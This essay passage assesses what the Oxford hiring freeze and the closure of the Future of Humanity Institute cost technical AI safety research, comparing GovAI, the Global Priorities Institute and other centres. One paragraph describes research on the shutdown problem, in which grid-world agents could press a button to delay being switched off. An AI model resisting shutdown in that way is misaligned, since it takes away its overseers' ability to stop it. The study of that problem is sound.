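If the ordinary chance of leaving was 20%, the case for blaming the freeze is much stronger. On average, fewer than one of the four would have left, and losing three would have been very unlikely. Two of the four had stayed for nine years, which could support the 20% figure, but their long service is partly why they are on the list. Technical researchers who left FHI after a year or two are easier to forget, and including them would raise the normal rate.

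The freeze's effect on arrivals is easier to judge. FHI took on at least five salaried technical researchers in the ten years before the freeze: Armstrong, Dewey, Evans, Leike and Kulveit. At that rate it would have recruited one or two more between the end of 2020 and the closure, and probably several, because it had much more money after 2018 than for most of that decade. It would also have kept taking in research scholars, who did much of the technical work, since the Research Scholars Programme tried to recruit in January 2021 and was not allowed to.

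The freeze probably caused at most two of the salaried technical departures and probably kept FHI from hiring at least two replacements, besides the scholars. Armstrong would probably have left anyway, because his plan to sell AI safety as a service needed a company. Kulveit is more likely to have stayed without the freeze, because he had trouble with the university over the COVID-19 grant. But lifting the hiring freeze would not by itself have made such a grant easier to accept.

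## What the date implies about the value of a university home

How much the loss of FHI's technical group matters depends on what its researchers could do only at Oxford, and on how much time and money Oxford took from them in return.

### What Oxford gave FHI

The university's name helped FHI most in the early years, when, as Sandberg recalls, many of its subjects met with "sneers of derision". In January 2011 Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind, spoke at FHI's first conference on AI. Stuart Russell gave the keynote at another in 2013. An unknown charity would have found it harder to get such people to Oxford to talk about superintelligent machines. Bostrom also seems to have thought the university's name helped, since his 2018 poem about FHI describes Oxford as a place where "our unusual proclivities are shielded from ridicule".

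In the discussion of Sandberg's report, one commenter suggested that FHI had at first relied on Oxford's prestige and later added more to it than it had taken. If so, Oxford's name became less useful to FHI as FHI became better known. By 2020 Armstrong and Evans could get AI researchers' attention without it, but somebody with no publications still had a lot to gain from it. The UK parliament invited Michael Cohen, who did his doctorate at Oxford, and others from FHI to present their work.

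Oxford also had doctoral students, whom only a university can provide. FHI's scholarships went to students of law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology, among other subjects, and doctoral students did much of the late technical work. But other departments supervised them, so a nearby charity could in principle have paid for the same students and given them desks. It could also have hosted the visitors who were almost always working in FHI's meeting rooms. People in new and scattered fields had few other places to meet, and they came for the company at least as much as for the university.

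FHI's researchers didn't have to teach or sell anything, so they could spend years on problems that no customer had yet. Ough credits Bostrom with creating this freedom by shielding his staff from the usual demands of academic life, and the large unrestricted grants after 2015 helped him do it. The university had sometimes restricted FHI's freedom. Sandberg writes that in the early years, FHI's appointment panels included outside faculty who had to be able to follow a candidate's work, which limited whom it could hire. A charity with the same donors and director could have offered as much freedom.

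### What Oxford cost

Releasing one small grant took 308 emails, which FHI's administrators turned into a joke unit called "the Oxford". At two minutes an email, one Oxford is about ten hours of work. The delay before anyone could spend the money probably did more harm than the lost hours.

University pay scales made it hard to hire both researchers and operations staff. Carrick Flynn, who had a law degree from Yale, started at FHI as a volunteer doing office chores and became a junior administrator. Bostrom told Ough that the job paid "next to nothing" because of the university's salary rules, and that Flynn could easily have got a job at a top Manhattan law firm. FHI could hire him at that salary because he believed in its mission, but it could not count on finding machine-learning engineers who felt the same.

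Hiring rules were a further problem. Besides the difficulty with senior people from other disciplines, Sandberg says FHI could not hire anyone without a conventional academic background, which in practice meant a postdoc from an elite university. This sometimes stopped it from appointing people from under-represented groups. The rule also suited technical AI safety poorly, since a good engineer may never have held an academic job.

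Sandberg adds that Oxford makes it almost impossible to dismiss people, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years to take chances on unusual candidates. But those short contracts are also why the university's later hiring freeze did so much damage. A commenter on Sandberg's report thought future organisations should set up outside universities and offer their staff reasonable job security.

Kulveit's COVID-19 forecasting project shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of a home at Oxford. FHI researchers set it up early in the pandemic, and it reached 10,000 users a day and gave tailored advice to officials in several governments. But when Kulveit wanted to forecast the pandemic worldwide and warn of a second wave, the university could not easily accept the money for this work. He told Ough that academia handles grants on a different timescale from a crisis, and that he came to worry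 about the same mismatch with other risks FHI studied.

FHI had all these problems before the hiring freeze, and would have continued to have them without it. Most universities have pay scales and slow grants offices, but the difficulty with other disciplines was more specific to FHI, because it came from housing an interdisciplinary institute in a philosophy faculty.

### Plans to keep Oxford and change the administrators

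Senior staff discussed four plans to rescue FHI. Three would have kept it in the university, under a chief executive, a college or the Faculty of Physics, and the fourth would have spun it out of Oxford altogether. Ough writes that staff were reluctant to leave because they valued the association with Oxford. They knew the drawbacks of being there better than anyone, and they still thought it was worth staying if somebody else handled the administration.

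This is decent evidence, but it comes from the people who had stayed. The governance team had left in 2021 and Armstrong by early 2022, so those still discussing rescue plans in 2023 probably valued Oxford more than the average FHI member had. An Oxford post can also help a researcher's career without improving the research. The staff may also have been thinking about money, since much of the 2018 grant was unspent and it is unclear whether FHI could have taken it elsewhere.

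The move to Physics would have been the most informative of the four, because FHI would have kept the name and the students under different administrators. That would have shown fairly quickly whether its problem was with Oxford or with one faculty. FHI staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy sabotaged the plan. Nobody has published evidence for this, and the physicists may have had their own doubts about taking on an institute with a reputation for being difficult.

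After the closure, several of the senior staff ended up outside universities. Bostrom told Ough that he had had his "fill of academia". Sandberg joined a new independent institute in Stockholm. Toby Ord went first to the Oxford Martin School, but by 2025 he was at Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford that is not affiliated with the university. Two of the technical researchers, however, chose other universities, Cohen in Berkeley and Kulveit in Prague. Kulveit had the most specific complaint about how Oxford handled money, yet he built his own group at a university, so he presumably objected more to Oxford's administration than to academic life.

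### The governance team after Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is the closest thing to an experiment in leaving the university. Its staff had the same employer, faculty and main funder as FHI's technical researchers, and they left within a year of the hiring freeze.

Sandberg says the GovAI team wanted to escape the faculty's restrictions. *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, the team's own announcement, gives a different trigger. Allan Dafoe, GovAI's director, had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind. GovAI could remain an Oxford research centre only if he held both posts, which the university would not allow. The team added that it had already been considering a non-profit, partly because the administrative overhead would be much lower, and that most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

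The two accounts are compatible. Dafoe's job explains why the team left in 2021, and the bureaucracy helps explain why it didn't stay and look for another director. The team also had a reason to be tactful in public, because it still needed the university's approval for FHI staff such as Ord and Ben Garfinkel to take part. But Sandberg's version leaves out Dafoe's job, which set the timing, and without it GovAI might have stayed in Oxford longer.

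The university's refusal was not necessarily obstructive, either. A reader of the announcement objected that an organisation co-led by a DeepMind employee would have a severe conflict of interest when studying how to regulate AI companies. GovAI answered that people with a clear conflict would withdraw from the decision, and that no single sector, whether industry, government or academia, would have a majority on its board. By the end of 2021 Garfinkel was acting director and Dafoe had become president. Oxford does allow some people to hold posts at both the university and GovAI. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) thanks one of them, Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is a senior research fellow at the university's school of government, and leads GovAI's work on international governance.

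GovAI raised money quickly. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* records that by July 2022 GovAI had received almost $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. GovAI was no longer subject to the faculty's rules, but it depended on the same donor as FHI, since about four-fifths of this money came from Open Philanthropy.

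GovAI then grew much faster than FHI could have done under the freeze. Its main training programme is a three-month fellowship for people new to the field. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the programme took 36 fellows that year, 50% more than in 2023, while applications rose from 670 to 9,700, or about 270 for each place. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 74 fellows, in London and Washington, and a research team that grew from 11 people to 17, about as many as worked in the whole of FHI in the middle of 2022. GovAI also took on 11 research scholars in 2025 and gave three earlier ones longer-term posts, a kind of promotion that an institute under a hiring freeze struggles to offer.

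By its own count, GovAI published more research in 2024 than in any earlier year, and had an even more productive year in 2025. Some of this research is close to technical AI safety. In 2024 its researchers wrote about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and catalogued open problems in "technical AI governance", the tools that regulators would need to check what companies tell them. Lewis Hammond, then still at FHI, co-wrote a GovAI paper on how to identify and monitor AI agents. But this work is meant to help governments and companies make decisions, and none of it continues FHI's research on how to design a safer learning agent.

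GovAI is therefore only a partial guide to what the technical researchers could have done. It left as a team, with a director, a research agenda and a network that was already mostly outside Oxford, whereas FHI's technical researchers worked on separate problems and left one at a time. GovAI was also lucky in its subject. Applications rose fourteenfold in a year because governments and companies suddenly wanted people who understood AI policy, not because of its move three years earlier. Governance research is also easy to move, since it needs colleagues and contacts more than computing power or doctoral supervision. The same is true of Drexler's essays, but not of experiments on language models.

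GovAI's hiring is the part of its experience that applies most directly to the technical group. The faculty's restrictions covered all of FHI, whatever people worked on. After GovAI left the university, some of the same people recruited freely with money from the same foundation. A technical team that left in 2021 could probably have done the same if it had found a leader.

### Other centres in Oxford and Cambridge

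For several years the Global Priorities Institute seemed to show that a big-picture institute could do well in the Faculty of Philosophy. It recruited while FHI could not, and it even found a director from outside philosophy. Eva Vivalt, an economist, explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to run it. FHI had found senior appointments of this kind nearly impossible, but because Vivalt was only on leave, Oxford did not have to find her a permanent post in economics.

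The Global Priorities Institute also did technical AI safety research. Its website lists several publications from 2024 and 2025 by Elliott Thornley on the shutdown problem, which is how to build a useful agent that neither stops people from switching it off nor tries to make them do it. Thornley's answer, drawn from decision theory, is that the agent should prefer one possible future to another only if it would run for the same length of time in both. It then has no reason to give up anything to hasten or delay its shutdown. With four colleagues, he trained simple agents in small grid worlds, where they could collect coins and press a button to delay shutdown. The reward shrank when an agent kept choosing the same length of run. The agents learned to choose between short and long runs more or less at random, and to collect coins efficiently in either case.

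Researchers could therefore do technical work in a philosophy faculty, at least if it was theoretical or small in scale. Thornley published from the same faculty in the last months of FHI's hiring freeze and afterwards, on a problem close to those Armstrong worked on at FHI.

But the Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, about fifteen months after FHI. It has given no reason. It may have run out of money or people willing to lead it, or the faculty may have decided it no longer wanted such institutes. The last possibility would matter most here, because FHI might then have closed by 2025 even without a freeze.

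The faculty has not turned against research centres in general. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy announced an Institute for Ethics in AI in June 2019, after a donation from the financier Stephen A. Schwarzman, and launched it in February 2021, a few months into FHI's hiring freeze. The institute is still part of the faculty, according to its *About the Institute*. The faculty could evidently find the staff to run a new AI institute when it wanted one. Setting up the institute may also have used administrators' time that FHI would otherwise have had. The Uehiro Centre, FHI's early neighbour, survives as the Uehiro Oxford Institute, whose *Annual Report 2026* (2026) covers the Parfit Memorial Lecture, a series on global priorities research that the Global Priorities Institute used to host.

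Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk began in 2012 with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former administrator, as its founding executive director. It was still running when FHI closed, but its current status is unclear. Because it covers all kinds of catastrophic risk, it is a useful comparison for FHI as a whole but not for the technical group.

| Centre | Home | Opened | Latest known position |
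|---|---|---|---|
| Uehiro Centre | Oxford | 2003 | Open in 2026, under a new name |
| FHI | Oxford, philosophy | 2005 | Closed in April 2024 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Cambridge | 2012 | Open when FHI closed |
| Global Priorities Institute | Oxford, philosophy | 2018 | Closed in July 2025 |
| GovAI | Independent since 2021 | 2018, inside FHI | 17 researchers in 2025 |
| Institute for Ethics in AI | Oxford, philosophy | 2021 | Open |

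An institute's intellectual independence matters as well as its survival. In the discussion of Sandberg's report, one commenter argued that FHI had protected its independence far better than the Cambridge centre, and that most organisations give in to the pressure to be respectable. He offered little evidence there. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that independence is hard to keep, and that Bostrom had often been right to accept worse relations with the faculty to preserve it. But he thought people were using FHI's independence to excuse bad administration. Administrative tasks such as filling in a risk assessment before a trip do not compromise anybody's research.

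### How the date changes the estimate

The following example uses invented numbers to show how choosing 2020 or 2024 as the end date affects an estimate of how much the university home mattered. Suppose FHI has 10 technical researchers in late 2020, 3 in early 2024 and none after the closure. A comparison centre that can hire throughout also starts with 10 and has 6 from early 2024 onwards.

| | Late 2020 | Early 2024 | After the closure |
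|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Comparison centre | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Gap | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Someone who thinks the technical work ended with the closure will compare early 2024 with the months after it, and conclude that Oxford lost three researchers. Someone who starts from the freeze will compare the whole change at FHI with the whole change at the other centre:

(0 − 10) − (6 − 10) = −6.

The same sum with early 2024 as the starting point is

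(0 − 3) − (6 − 6) = −3.

Dating the end to the 2024 closure halves the estimated effect, because the freeze had already done half of the damage by then. Counting all ten of FHI's researchers as lost overstates the effect, because four would have left whatever Oxford did.

The understatement is worse if we count years of work. If the gap grows steadily from zero to three researchers between late 2020 and the closure, Oxford loses about 5 researcher-years before it closes FHI and another 6 every year afterwards. By December 2026 the total is about 21. Someone who starts counting at the closure and counts only three missing people gets 8.

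The estimate of six depends entirely on the comparison centre. Both centres start with ten people and FHI ends with none, so the effect equals the number of people the other centre still has. If it keeps only three, the estimate is the same for both dates and the freeze did no harm. If it closes in July 2025, as the Global Priorities Institute did, the gap disappears from then on and the total loss is about 13 researcher-years.

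FHI's real numbers were smaller but followed the same pattern. It had four salaried researchers with a known line of technical research at the end of 2020 and one or two just before it closed. Counting only the one or two technical posts lost in the 2024 closure understates Oxford's loss, because it omits the recruits who never came and anyone the freeze had already driven away.

The two estimates also measure the value of different things. In the example, a university home that can't hire is worth three researchers, the number FHI still has when it loses that home, while one that can hire is worth six. The closure of an institute already under a hiring freeze therefore doesn't show that universities matter little to technical AI safety. GovAI's case doesn't show this either, because in 2021 it was choosing between independence and an institute that could rarely hire anyone, and independence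 was plainly better. Other university groups, such as the Berkeley centre, kept recruiting throughout.

### A longer record of work elsewhere

An earlier date also supports a less gloomy conclusion. If the technical group broke up in the years after 2020, its members have had a long time to show how they manage without it. Armstrong has been running a company for nearly five years, and Evans's later results are well known. If established researchers badly needed Oxford, that should be obvious by now. Someone who dates the end to April 2024 has less than three years of evidence, and could still attribute the researchers' success to work they had begun at FHI.

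This argument is good for established people, but it has two weaknesses. Those who succeeded after leaving are the ones whose later work is easiest to find. They also took with them what they had gained at FHI. Evans acquired his collaborators and reputation during at least six years there, so his success outside is little evidence that he could have started outside. The move may even have helped him, since experiments on language models need engineers, and Oxford made it hard to hire them.

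If established people do equally well elsewhere, the loss to the field is smaller than the loss to Oxford. In the invented example, suppose two of the six missing people are established researchers who carry on in other jobs, and four are newcomers FHI never hired. If half of the newcomers enter the field another way, Oxford is six researchers short but the field is only two short. An early date therefore makes the loss to Oxford look larger, but it also gives more reason to think the loss to the field was small.

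Nobody can check what became of the people who would have applied to the Research Scholars Programme in 2021, because there is no record of them as a group. The achievements of Armstrong and Evans are no guide to how they fared. Junior people had more to gain from Oxford than senior researchers did in almost every way, because they needed supervision, a recognised name on their first papers and, in many cases, a doctorate. Stephanie Lin was first author on TruthfulQA, and the freeze soon closed the kind of post that led to such work. The Global Priorities Institute had a similar role for economists, and its junior researchers went on to places such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT.

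Newcomers can also train outside a university, as GovAI's 74 fellows did. But GovAI had 270 applicants for each place in 2024. With so few openings, people who miss one can't easily find another, so closing even a small programme is a real loss. A three-month fellowship also gives people much less time to learn than two years at FHI, let alone a doctorate.

For established researchers, the best-funded alternative is an AI company, where safety research can conflict with the business. Jan Leike left OpenAI over disagreements about safety in May 2024, a month after FHI closed, though he then joined Anthropic, another AI company. A researcher who wants to avoid that conflict altogether needs an employer outside the industry.

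Oxford did not give its staff full independence, as Bostrom's suspension showed, but it had no AI product to protect and therefore no commercial reason to object to their findings. Evans has the same advantage at his non-profit, where he could publish unflattering results about GPT-4o without asking OpenAI's permission.
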